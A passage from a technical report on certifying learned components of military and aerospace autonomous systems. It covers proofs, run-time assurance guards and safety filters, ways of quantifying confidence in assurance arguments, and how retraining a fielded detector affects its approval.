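A proof can cover a larger region if a second network generates the images. In another set of problems, a generator produced pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, using four more numbers to vary the surroundings. The tools had to prove that the network being tested would estimate the distance correctly for a whole range of these numbers. The best two proved this in 8 of the 21 problems and disproved it in 12. An army could train a similar generator to produce images of soldiers in the rain, but the proof would cover only the images it can produce.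 If it never produces one of a soldier in a wheel rut, the board will not learn from the proof whether the detector would miss him.

Proofs are therefore more useful for a network that takes a few meaningful numbers than for one that takes images. If a network set the supply vehicle's speed from the distance to an obstacle and the slope of the road, engineers could prove that the vehicle always slows down in time. A programme might offer such a proof where it can't usefully analyse the code, although MIL-STD-882E doesn't list this as an alternative. The proof would apply only to the weights that the engineers checked, so a retrained network would need a new one.

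In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list formal checks of a network's properties as evidence for learned parts of aircraft, along with evidence about requirements, training data, performance and the finished software. They leave open how much of this evidence is enough for a given level of danger. A board would face the same question if it had a proof that a network was robust on 10,000 photographs of soldiers and had to decide what this implied about the next soldier on the road.

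### A monitor, a switch and a backup

Run-time assurance needs no proof about the network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the basic design, in which a simple mechanism stands between the learned controller and the vehicle. Several times a second, it goes through the following loop:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as "keep driving at 10 m/s".
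2. A monitor uses the vehicle's position and speed to calculate whether the command is safe.
3. If it is safe, the command goes to the vehicle unchanged.
4. If it isn't, a switch disconnects the learned controller and connects a simple backup controller, which applies the brakes.
5. When a stated condition holds, such as a clear road ahead, the switch reconnects the learned controller.

The monitor can't wait until the vehicle breaks the safety rule. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore has to keep the vehicle within a smaller set of states from which the backup can still succeed. For the supply vehicle, engineers can describe this set with a safety function:

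h = distance − v²/(2a) − v × delay

Here v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. The function h gives the distance that would remain between the vehicle and the person if the vehicle braked fully now. At 10 m/s on dry ground, with a person 20 metres away, h is 20 − 10 − 5 = 5 metres. On wet ground it is 20 − 16.7 − 5 = −1.7 metres, so the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

Some systems move in ways too complicated for a simple formula like this. Their monitors instead simulate the backup manoeuvre repeatedly during operation and switch to it when the predicted path comes too close to danger. This takes more computing, and the prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes.

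The guard's designers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but they don't need to know how the learned controller works, so verification doesn't get harder if that controller becomes ten times larger. For the same reason, a guard can be used with a controller that keeps learning after deployment. But Hobbs and colleagues don't regard run-time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the learned controller. A vehicle that needs its guard at every encounter will stop constantly, and any fault in the guard will soon matter.

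### Changing a command as little as possible

A switch can be abrupt because it lets the supply vehicle drive at full speed until h reaches zero and then brakes as hard as possible. If it returns control to the learned controller too early, the vehicle may also jerk as the two controllers repeatedly alternate, which engineers call chattering. A safety filter instead adjusts the learned command only as much as safety requires.

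Suppose the learned controller proposes an acceleration, which is negative when it wants the vehicle to brake. The filter chooses the nearest acceleration u that satisfies a safety condition:

minimise (u − u_learned)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −k × h

The left side of the condition is how fast h is changing, and k is a constant the engineers choose. The condition lets h fall quickly when h is large, more slowly as h gets smaller, and not at all when h is zero. If the vehicle starts with h above zero and always satisfies this condition, h never becomes negative.

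For a person standing still, the condition works out as u ≤ (k × h − v)/(v/a + delay). With k set to 1 per second, a vehicle at 10 m/s on dry ground must satisfy u ≤ (h − 10)/2.5. If the learned controller proposes a constant speed throughout, the filter responds as follows:

| Distance to the person, at 10 m/s | h | Largest acceleration allowed | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 15 m | 2 m/s² | Keeps its speed |
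| 25 m | 10 m | 0 | Keeps its speed |
| 20 m | 5 m | −2 m/s² | Brakes gently |
| 15 m | 0 | −4 m/s² | Brakes hard |

The filter starts to brake about 10 metres earlier than the switch would, and more gently. (This version treats the delay only as a reserve of distance. A real filter would need a model of how the brakes respond, because a gentle command that takes effect half a second late could use up the reserve.)

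Researchers disagree about which design is better. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering with switches and describe a filter's output as smooth, although a filter needs more computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering as a problem for filters too, and favors a switch where computing power is limited and time is short. Either design could suit the supply vehicle, since its safety function takes almost no time to calculate.

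Both designs depend on the numbers that go into h. If a filter is set for dry ground when the road is wet, it will calculate that the vehicle has 5 metres to spare at a point where a collision is unavoidable. If a person is running towards the vehicle, h must also include the distance they will cover. And if the guard can't detect people beyond 20 metres, it has to limit the vehicle to about 9.5 m/s on wet ground even when the road looks empty, because someone may be standing just out of range.

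Tests on hardware can reveal such mistakes. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot arm designed to grasp debris in space, with run-time monitors based on its 20 requirements. The monitors detected faults that the researchers deliberately introduced. The experiments also showed that some requirements looked satisfactory in simulation even though the physical robot had limitations that the simulation missed.

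The distance in h is the hardest value to get right for the supply vehicle, because its learned component is a detector. A filter that gets its distances from the detector will let the vehicle drive at anyone the detector misses. The radar guard helps because it measures distance without relying on the detector.

### An airworthiness argument built on a filter

Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Bridging the Gap* how a filter could also help an aircraft with a learned controller meet the airworthiness criteria in MIL-HDBK-516C. The team came from two software companies, Dependable Computing and Galois, and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

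The handbook assumes that engineers will verify the controller and the aircraft, and conclude from this that the aircraft is safe. They can't complete that verification when the controller is a neural network. Rowanhill and colleagues instead have the engineers verify some simpler properties of the network and the aircraft, and show that the filter passes on only commands that satisfy the safety limits.

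The team went through the handbook's sections on system safety and software, and identified two criteria that a neural controller would struggle to meet in the usual way:

| Criterion | What it requires | How far the filter argument goes |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3.3 | Evaluate the software to eliminate hazardous events | Covers only the hazards that the filter's limits prevent |
| 15.2.3 | Have a method for integrating the system and verifying all its functions | No limitation identified |

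They then wrote an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation for the claim that the combined system is safe even when the network proposes an unsafe command. A central part of the case is the argument that if the aircraft is within its safety limits now, the filter can always find a command that keeps it within them at the next step, so the aircraft stays within them for as long as the system is in control.

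That argument needs 51 pieces of evidence. Most numerous are proofs and other mathematical analysis, and the rest include simulations, expert reviews, measured delays and limits on disturbances such as wind. The engineers have to show that their model of the aircraft is accurate enough and that the safety limits don't conflict with one another. A board would still have to judge much of this evidence, but the evidence would concern a model of how an aircraft moves, which engineers understand far better than a network's weights.

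The argument only partly satisfies criterion 14.3.3, because a filter that keeps an aircraft away from the ground does nothing about a fire. The team didn't have time to analyse several other important sections of the handbook, including those on systems and on control. They also wrote the case for an abstract design, and don't report that an airworthiness authority has accepted it for a real aircraft.

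### Experience in flight

The US Air Force already uses run-time assurance on the F-16 fighter to guard against mistakes by human pilots. In 2014 it began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

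The system continually predicts the path of this one manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path gets too close to the ground, the system starts the manoeuvre and continues it until the aircraft is clear. Pilots trusted the system partly because they had learned the same manoeuvre in training.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to decide that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to pull up.

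The system also must not cause an accident itself. A faulty navigation sensor could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it checks its own inputs and doesn't intervene if a part it relies on has failed. It is also inactive during landing and in-flight refuelling. An army that installed a similar guard on the supply vehicle would have to list when the guard is off and find other evidence of safety for those times.

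The 2016 rescue shows that a guard can work in an emergency, but not how well one would work with a learned controller. Pilots rarely fly at the ground, whereas a badly trained network might do so repeatedly, or put the aircraft in an unusual situation that the guard's designers had not considered.

The US Air Force and DARPA have used the X-62A, a modified F-16, to test learned controllers since December 2022. In September 2023, one of these controllers flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could turn the controller off, but DARPA reported that they did not need to during the dogfights. In its first ten months, the programme made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

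These flights show that a dependable backup, in this case a human one, lets engineers test software that nobody could certify yet. They are weak evidence of how often the software fails. Even 21 flights without a problem would rule out only failure rates above about 13% per flight, and that assumes the software stayed the same throughout.

### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* programme used both proofs and run-time guards. According to Ellis and colleagues, it used formal methods at the design stage to show that a system is correct, then monitored the system in operation.

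One of the programme's test cases was a low-cost underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable while avoiding obstacles. It has no GPS, can communicate very little and has to cope with currents that its designers can't fully predict. A neural network divides the sonar image into regions to distinguish the pipe from its surroundings.

Farrell and colleagues report verifying properties of these networks and some aspects of the whole vehicle's behaviour. During a mission, software monitors the vehicle and calculates where it could end up, allowing for uncertainty about its surroundings. The team also drew bowtie diagrams, which put a hazardous event in the middle, its possible causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the safeguards in between. An assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation set out the argument for the whole mission.

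This is good evidence that one team can combine all these methods on a real vehicle with a learned component. The account doesn't report how often the vehicle failed with and without the monitors, or how many trials the proofs made unnecessary. An army would need these figures to decide whether the extra work is worthwhile.

### How much testing a guard can save

As the supply vehicle's assurance case showed, an independent guard can greatly reduce the testing needed. If the limit is one collision in a million encounters and the guard fails once in 1,000, the network has to get through about 3,000 test encounters without a failure, instead of 3 million. Testing the guard takes another 3,000.

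An imperfect guard can still be useful. Hobbs and colleagues mention that test pilots knew the F-16's system was 98% reliable. If the supply vehicle's guard missed one person in 50, the network would have to miss no more than one in 20,000. Supporting that claim would take about 60,000 encounters, which is still a fiftieth of 3 million.

All these savings disappear if the network and the guard tend to miss the same people. The following table assumes that the network misses one person in 1,000:

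| Share of the network's misses that the guard also misses | Chance of a collision per encounter | Chance over 500 encounters | Failure-free encounters the network would need to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 200 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 20 | 300,000 |
| All of them | 10⁻³ | 39% | 3 million |

In the last row the guard is worthless, although it could still pass its own tests with only one miss in 1,000.

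The two systems don't need to share any parts for this to happen. Suppose that in clear weather the network and the guard each miss one person in 2,000, and in heavy rain each misses one in 20. If 1% of encounters take place in heavy rain, each system misses about one person in 1,000 overall. Multiplying these averages gives one collision in a million encounters. But even if the two systems fail independently within each kind of weather, in heavy rain both miss the same person once in 400 encounters. The true overall rate is therefore about one collision in 40,000 encounters, 25 times the calculated rate.

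Other shared causes of failure are less visible. The same engineers may have written the requirements for both systems and forgotten about people lying down. The two systems may also share a clock or power supply. They certainly share the brakes, so if the brakes fail, neither the guard nor the network can stop the vehicle.

Changing the radar or camera can remove some shared causes of failure, but restricting the conditions in which the vehicle may drive is often easier. If the army stops the vehicle in heavy rain, the chance of a collision in this example falls to one in 4 million encounters, without any improvement to the network or the guard. The army then needs a sensor that can reliably detect heavy rain while operating in it.

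## How confidence in an argument can inform the decision to accept risk

The estimate of one collision in 4 million encounters depends on the rain sensor. If the vehicle always stops in heavy rain, the chance of a fatal collision over its 500 encounters is about one in 8,000, which is a Serious risk. If it never stops, the chance is about one in 80, which is a High risk. The risk assessment gives the severity and probability of the collision, and the argument gives the reasons to believe that probability. The risk matrix does not record how strong those reasons are, so an official could receive the same "Serious" rating for a vehicle with a well-tested rain sensor and for one whose sensor nobody has tested in rain.

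### From a weak claim to a signature

The risk assessment also shows how strong a claim needs to be. The risk stays Serious as long as the collision rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter, so the vehicle could fail to stop in about 7% of heavy-rain encounters before the risk became High. Engineers could then deal with the claim in five steps:

1. They write down what the estimate depends on, which is that the sensor stops the vehicle in at least 93% of heavy-rain encounters.
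2. They name a specific reason to doubt it (a defeater), for example that mud could cover the sensor.
3. They recalculate the risk as if the doubt were correct. A covered sensor would make the risk High, so this doubt matters.
4. They run a test, restrict the vehicle's use so that the doubt no longer applies, or leave it as a remaining risk.
5. They record the outcome with the hazard, and the official who signs receives a list of the doubts that remain.

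| Doubt | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor may miss heavy rain | Test: 42 separate spells of heavy rain | With no misses, 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 7% |
| The radar may miss the same people in deep ruts as the detector | Operating limit: only roads that engineers have recently levelled | The doubt no longer applies on permitted roads |
| A wet tarpaulin may hide someone from both the camera and the radar | Remaining risk | The official accepts it by name |

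*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) sorts remaining doubts by their consequences. A significant doubt exceeds the threshold for concern by itself, so engineers have to fix it. Minor doubts are each below the threshold but could exceed it together. They are manageable if their number and combined effect stay small enough. Negligible doubts would not matter even if there were many.

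The risk matrix can provide the threshold. The supply vehicle's estimated rate is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, and it can rise by about 1.75 × 10⁻⁶ before the risk becomes High. If the tarpaulin problem adds 10⁻⁷, the risk would stay below High with up to 17 doubts of that size.

British nuclear regulators faced a similar problem in the early 1990s with the Sizewell B reactor. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011, *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*). A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for the simpler hardware backup. The regulators accepted the weaker claim for the software on evidence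 that included extensive code analysis. Tests done after the reactor was licensed supported this claim with high confidence.

A study group that met after the Sizewell decision suggested that assessors should have a duty to be as confident as reasonably practicable. This would add to the existing expectation in British law that risks be as low as reasonably practicable. Regulators had not adopted the suggestion when Bishop and colleagues wrote. For the supply vehicle, such a duty would make it hard to justify skipping 42 cheap tests of a rain sensor.

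### Adding up the doubts in an argument

Some researchers express confidence as the probability that a claim is true, which is different from the probability of an accident. If an assessor is 95% confident that the vehicle hits at most one person in a million, the other 5% is the chance that the true rate is higher, perhaps only slightly.

Suppose a conclusion needs three premises and the assessor holds each with confidence 0.95. In the worst case, the doubts don't overlap and add up to 0.15, so the confidence that all three premises are true is 0.85. If the premises are independent, it is 0.95³, or about 0.857.

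Whether an assessor multiplies confidences or adds doubts, the calculated confidence falls quickly as an argument grows. Six published assurance cases contained an average of 110 pieces of evidence, according to *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026). If an assessor were 99% confident in each of 110 independent pieces, multiplying those confidences would give only 33% confidence in all of them. Adding the 1% doubt in each piece would give a total doubt of 110%, so that method would guarantee no confidence at all.

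Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, considered a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The claim depended on detecting a new kind of cyber attack, revising the safety case and then removing the system, and they put their confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying these figures gives 22% confidence in the claim. Adding the doubts about each step instead gives 115%, which leaves no confidence in it.

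Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, used these two calculations, but by 2025 they no longer recommended them for general use. Their newer method chooses a calculation according to how the sub-claims are related:

| Relation between the sub-claims | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They cover different situations | Weighted average | 90% confidence by day and 70% at night, with 80% of the concern about daytime, gives 86% |
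| They support the same claim in independent ways | Multiply the doubts | 5% doubt after testing and 10% after code analysis gives 0.5% |
| Each depends on the one before | Multiply the confidences | 95% that the sensor detects rain and 99% that the vehicle then stops gives 94% |

The assessor must still multiply the result by their confidence that the relation is the right one. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95% confidence and code analysis raises it to 99.5%. They then multiply by 90% confidence that the two methods are independent enough, which gives just under 90%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, but nobody has found anything wrong with the tests, so a sensible assessor would keep the 95%.

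### How a small doubt can outweigh a tiny risk

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derived a cautious way to combine doubt about an argument with the risk it claims to establish. Let x be the doubt about the whole argument and p the claimed probability of failure. If the argument is right, the probability of failure is at most p. If it is wrong, the most pessimistic assumption is that the system always fails. The overall probability of failure is therefore at most:

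x + (1 − x)p

With x = 0.05 and p = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 0.05, or one failure in 20. Improving the vehicle until p was 10⁻⁹ would hardly change it, because almost all of the bound comes from the doubt. Even if the bound applies to the vehicle's whole life instead of each encounter, the engineers would have to be more than 99.95% confident in their argument to keep the risk at Serious.

It is unrealistic to assume that a flawed argument means the vehicle hits everyone it meets. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest estimating the risk if the argument is wrong, and weighting the two estimates by the confidence in the argument. The table does this for 5% doubt and a claimed rate of one collision in a million encounters:

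| Collision rate if the argument is wrong | Chance of a collision over 500 encounters | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.07% | Serious |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | High |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | High |
| Every encounter | 5% | High |

A board therefore needs to know how badly wrong the argument could be, as well as how likely it is to be wrong. The radar guard's own trials help with the first question. If the guard really misses at most one person in 1,000, the last row is impossible even if the detector never works.

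The same effect appears in experts' opinions. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 specialists to judge the failure probability of a safety system after a presentation, further information and a group discussion. Three doubters gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, but the average failure probability from their judgements was about one in 100, because they also gave a small chance to much worse rates.

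### Using trials to reduce the doubt

An engineer who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands is wrong to treat one failure in 1,000 as certain to be a safe estimate. Bishop and colleagues examined this error, which they had met in practice. With 1% doubt, the bound gives a cautious probability of failure of about one in 100, ten times worse than the engineer's estimate.

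They called this conservatism "very unforgiving" unless engineers can add extensive evidence of failure-free operation. Such evidence helps because even one safe encounter shows that the vehicle does not hit everyone it meets. Conservative Bayesian methods take the little that an assessor is willing to state, such as 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁶, and find the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with that statement and the trial results.

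After n safe encounters, the most pessimistic beliefs put 95% of the probability on a rate of exactly p = 10⁻⁶ and the other 5% on some worse rate, q. If q is very high, the vehicle would almost certainly have hit someone during the trials. If q is very low, it does little harm. The worst value is therefore in between, at roughly 1/n. Bayes' theorem gives the chance of a collision in the next encounter:

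[(1 − x)p(1 − p)ⁿ + xq(1 − q)ⁿ] / [(1 − x)(1 − p)ⁿ + x(1 − q)ⁿ]

| Safe encounters | Cautious chance of a collision in the next one | Largest chance over 500 encounters | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10⁻² | 5% | High |
| 300 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% | High |
| 3,000 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.4% | High |
| 30,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.08% | Serious |

In this example, the argument reduces the number of encounters needed from hundreds of thousands or millions to 30,000. But that reduction depends on the initial 95% confidence, which is still a judgement. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence gets a rate of about 10⁻⁵ from the same 30,000 encounters, and the risk stays High.

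The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If the main doubt about the argument is whether dummies resemble soldiers, testing with another 30,000 dummies will not reduce that doubt.

### An assurance measure for a taxiing aircraft

A confidence figure is easier to check when it concerns something engineers can measure. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) calculates one for an uncrewed aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network with about 100 layers uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer.

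Their assurance measure is the probability that the aircraft is really within 2 metres of the centre line. It comes from a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities affect one another over time. The model works as follows:

1. It divides the aircraft's possible positions across the runway into nine intervals.
2. A separate set of 280 decision trees uses the camera image to estimate the probability of each interval.
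3. A monitor checks whether the image is unlike the training data. If it is, the model gives the image less weight.
4. The model combines this with the aircraft's previous position and the neural network's earlier estimates.
5. It adds up the probabilities of the seven intervals within 2 metres, and predicts how they will change over the next two seconds.

In one simulated run the measure was about 95%. The team decided that the claim no longer held once the model gave at least a 30% probability that the aircraft was over 2 metres off course. They chose this threshold with their industrial partners to balance the danger of leaving the runway against stopping too often. The software turned the measure into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

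The researchers compared the measure with the neural network's own estimates in a flight simulator, using two versions of the network trained in different conditions:

| Version and test conditions | Safe positions the network recognised | Safe positions the measure recognised | Unsafe positions the network recognised | Unsafe positions the measure recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, clear, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
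| First, clear, 10:15 | 83% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| First, overcast, 07:30 | 87% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Second, overcast, 12:15 | 100% | 80% | 1% | 99% |
| Second, clear, 11:45 | 100% | 98% | 20% | 80% |

At 12:15 under cloud, the second network missed 99% of the cases in which the aircraft was too far from the centre line. The measure caught almost all of them, but it also raised a false alarm in a fifth of safe positions. This is good evidence that, at least in simulation, a separate model can detect when a learned component is unreliable. Asaadi and colleagues were only "cautiously optimistic" about the model and acknowledge that their validation was not exhaustive. The model also covers only one property, so it would not warn of an obstacle on the runway.

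An official who accepts the risk could use such a measure to set an operating limit. For example, the supply vehicle might have to slow down whenever the probability that its detector is working properly falls below a stated value. Somebody would have to certify the software that calculates this probability, and in this case that software includes learned parts of its own.

### Belief functions and beliefs in words

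A single probability cannot distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. An assessor might give 50% to "the radar can see people in ruts" because half the trials failed, or because nobody has run any. Dempster-Shafer theory, which generalises probability, represents the two separately. The assessor could assign 0.6 to the claim being true and 0.1 to its being false, and leave 0.3 uncommitted. Belief in the claim is then 0.6, and its plausibility, the highest value that belief could reach with further evidence, is 0.9.

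Diemert and Weber describe one such method, by Idmessaoud and colleagues. For each piece of evidence, the assessor rates how acceptable the claim is and how sure they are of that rating, each on a five-level scale. The assessor must also set several parameters for every step of the argument. Formulas then combine the ratings up to the top claim.

*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) lets assessors state their beliefs in words instead of numbers. Diemert and Weber point out that it is hard to say why a confidence of 0.93 is acceptable and 0.92 is not, and that managers may take 0.93 to mean a 7% chance of failure. In Certus, a word such as "high" stands for a fuzzy set, a range with gradual edges. In their example, values from 0.6 to 0.8 are definitely high, and values a little outside that range are partly high.

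Engineers write a rule for each step of the argument. For the supply vehicle, one rule could be that if belief in the independence of the guard and the detector is low, belief in the top claim is low too, however well each performed in its own trials. A reviewer can read and dispute such a rule without knowing probability theory. The more credible a defeater is, the more it can lower belief in a claim.

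The later version has nine levels, from "reject" to "certain". *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) describes a method for using them. The engineers agree on the criteria for deployment before they assess the objections and evidence, which should make it harder for a programme under pressure to decide afterwards that "medium" is good enough.

Diemert and Weber estimate that a case with about 350 elements would take 13 hours to assess with Certus, 14 with a Bayesian network and 26 with the Dempster-Shafer method. They calculated these figures rather than timing actual assessments, assuming five minutes for an average piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a step in the argument. They acknowledge that some evidence needs a much longer review.

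### When the calculations give implausible answers

NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 techniques for calculating confidence. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to check whether the results remained plausible. Nine techniques gave implausible results. Of the other three, two had no worked example that the researchers could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for this purpose.

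One technique gave a confidence score of 0.80 to the claim that a system's 21 hazards were under control. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about one hazard strongly unfavourable, the score fell only to 0.77 and the argument still passed. They then counted 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. The score dropped to 0.08 and the argument failed.

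Another technique calculated confidence that a system was safe, partly from confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Reducing confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. A third technique judged a hazard log by whether someone independent had checked it and whether there was information about the staff's competence. With two engineers known to be incompetent, the log could still get a very high score, because the technique counted evidence of their incompetence as information about competence.

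There was little evidence to support these techniques. One team tested its technique on 31 master's students, but apparently used the same answers to set the technique's parameters and to judge its accuracy. Another team surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its technique would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for fielding a critical system.

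Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these failures come from using one calculation for several purposes. In their method, assessors first check that the reasoning is sound and resolve the defeaters, and only then calculate confidence. If there were strong evidence against the control for one hazard, they would reject the argument before calculating anything. The method also multiplies by confidence in the hazard list, so an almost worthless list would reduce confidence in safety to almost nothing.

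Bloomfield and Rushby answer the objection about grouping less convincingly. If an assessor has 95% confidence in one sub-claim and 50% in another, the average is 72.5%. Splitting the first into ten sub-claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because each smaller sub-claim would have less evidence and deserve less confidence. That is reasonable, but it relies on assessors lowering their confidence to match. They do not report an experiment testing whether separate teams would reach similar figures for the same system, which is one of the tests Graydon and Holloway proposed.

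### Whether confidence should stay in words

Numbers can make a weak judgement look precise. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously worried about the space shuttle's rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on calculated risks that were far too low. Describing a risk in words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, officials understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways.

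Even people who develop these calculations often give them a limited role. The slides *CLARISSA Confidence Measures* state that probabilistic doubt "is not used for overall decisions" and that one of its uses is to help assessors find the weak parts of an argument. *Assurance 2.0* relates confidence to how many potential defeaters the engineers have dealt with and how serious they were. This is harder to express as one number, and a long list of trivial defeaters could make an argument look stronger than it is, but an official can read the list and ask what is missing.

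Confidence calculations are most useful for comparing options. If halving the doubt about the rain sensor changes the result much more than halving the doubt about the brakes, the army knows where to spend its test budget, even if neither figure is accurate. The case for using them to decide whether to field a system is much weaker, because nobody has shown that higher calculated confidence goes with fewer accidents.

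An army could take confidence into account without calculating it by sending each decision to the official who would have to accept the risk if the most serious unresolved doubt turned out to be correct. While the supply vehicle's rain sensor was untested, the decision would go to the component acquisition executive as a High risk. After the sensor had passed its 42 tests, a programme executive officer could accept the risk instead.

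## Approving updates to a fielded system

When an official accepts the risk of the supply vehicle, they sign for the version that the testers examined. Six months later, the developers may have thousands of new images from the field. They retrain the detector in a laboratory, check it and install it on each vehicle between missions. The new detector is also a frozen model, but its weights differ from those that passed the trials, so somebody has to decide how much of the old approval still holds.

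### What an approval depends on

The supply vehicle's approval depends on evidence about the detector's parameters, its training data, the vehicle's sensors and the operating domain. Changing one of these can undermine evidence about the others.

| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the detector on new images | Detection trials, proofs about the network, and the claim that the guard picks up the people the detector misses | Brake tests and the guard's own trials |
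| Technicians fit a camera with a wider lens | Detection trials, and the claim that the training images resemble what the camera records | Brake tests and the guard's own trials |
| Engineers compress the network to run on a cheaper computer | Detection trials, proofs about the network and the half-second delay | Brake tests and checks of the training data |
| The army allows driving on wet roads | Stopping distance and both sets of detection trials | Proofs about the network |

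The claim about the guard is easy to overlook because the design review that supports it describes separate sensors, mountings and power supplies, which don't change when the developers retrain the detector. But the retrained detector misses different people, and nobody has checked whether the guard misses them too.

The last row involves no new software. Soldiers often find new uses for equipment. The US Defense Department's autonomy guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. A change of procedure can matter as much. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can apparently carry out a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. If a military dropped that step, the drone could become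 an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 without any change to its detector.

### How a better average can hide new failures

Suppose the supply vehicle's detector often misses people who are lying down. The developers add many images of them and retrain it. They then run both versions on recordings of 100,000 encounters. All the figures here are invented.

| People in the recordings | Encounters | Missed by the old detector | Missed by the new detector |
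|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, without a load | 88,000 | 44 | 26 |
| Lying or crawling | 2,000 | 40 | 10 |
| Carrying a load | 10,000 | 10 | 30 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **94** | **66** |

The new detector misses 30% fewer people overall, but it misses three times as many people carrying loads. This can happen because the detector uses the same weights for every image. Training adjusts those weights to reduce the total error, and if few of the new images show people carrying loads, doing worse on those images adds very little to the total.

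The old detector found at least 20 of the 30 people carrying loads whom the new one misses. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) calls such cases negative flips and proposes training methods that reduce them. Comparing the two detectors' average scores cannot reveal them, because improvements on other cases offset the new failures.

The effect on risk depends on where the vehicle operates. If the radar guard misses one person in 1,000 independently of the detector, the new version is less likely to have a collision overall on an ordinary road. At an ammunition depot, where 80% of the people it meets might be carrying something, the chance of a collision rises from about 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter. This crosses the boundary between Serious and High risk at 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the component acquisition executive would have to accept the risk.

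Repeating the original trial would probably not expose the problem. Of 3,000 staged encounters in the usual mixture, only 300 would involve people carrying loads, and the new detector has about a 40% chance of detecting all of them. In a trial with 3,000 people carrying loads, it would almost certainly miss at least one, but the testers would run that trial only if somebody had thought of loads as a separate category.

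The soldiers who work with the vehicle may also have learned when not to trust it. They might take extra care when lying beside the road, but walk in front of it carrying a crate because it has always stopped. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate model can make a human-AI team perform worse if it makes new errors that its users do not expect.

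### Full re-approval and regression testing

The most thorough response to an update is to approve the vehicle again from the beginning, with a new hazard analysis, new trials and a new signature. If the update involves a different camera or a much wider operating domain, little of the old evidence may be worth keeping. After a small retraining, much of the work would produce the same results as before. For example, training the detector on more photographs is no reason to measure the brakes again.

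Regression testing repeats earlier tests to find out whether a change has made anything worse. A change-impact analysis decides which tests to repeat, and an assurance case makes this easier because it already records what each claim depends on. For the retrained detector, the engineers would:

1. List everything that differs between the two versions, including software libraries and the confidence score at which the detector reports a person.
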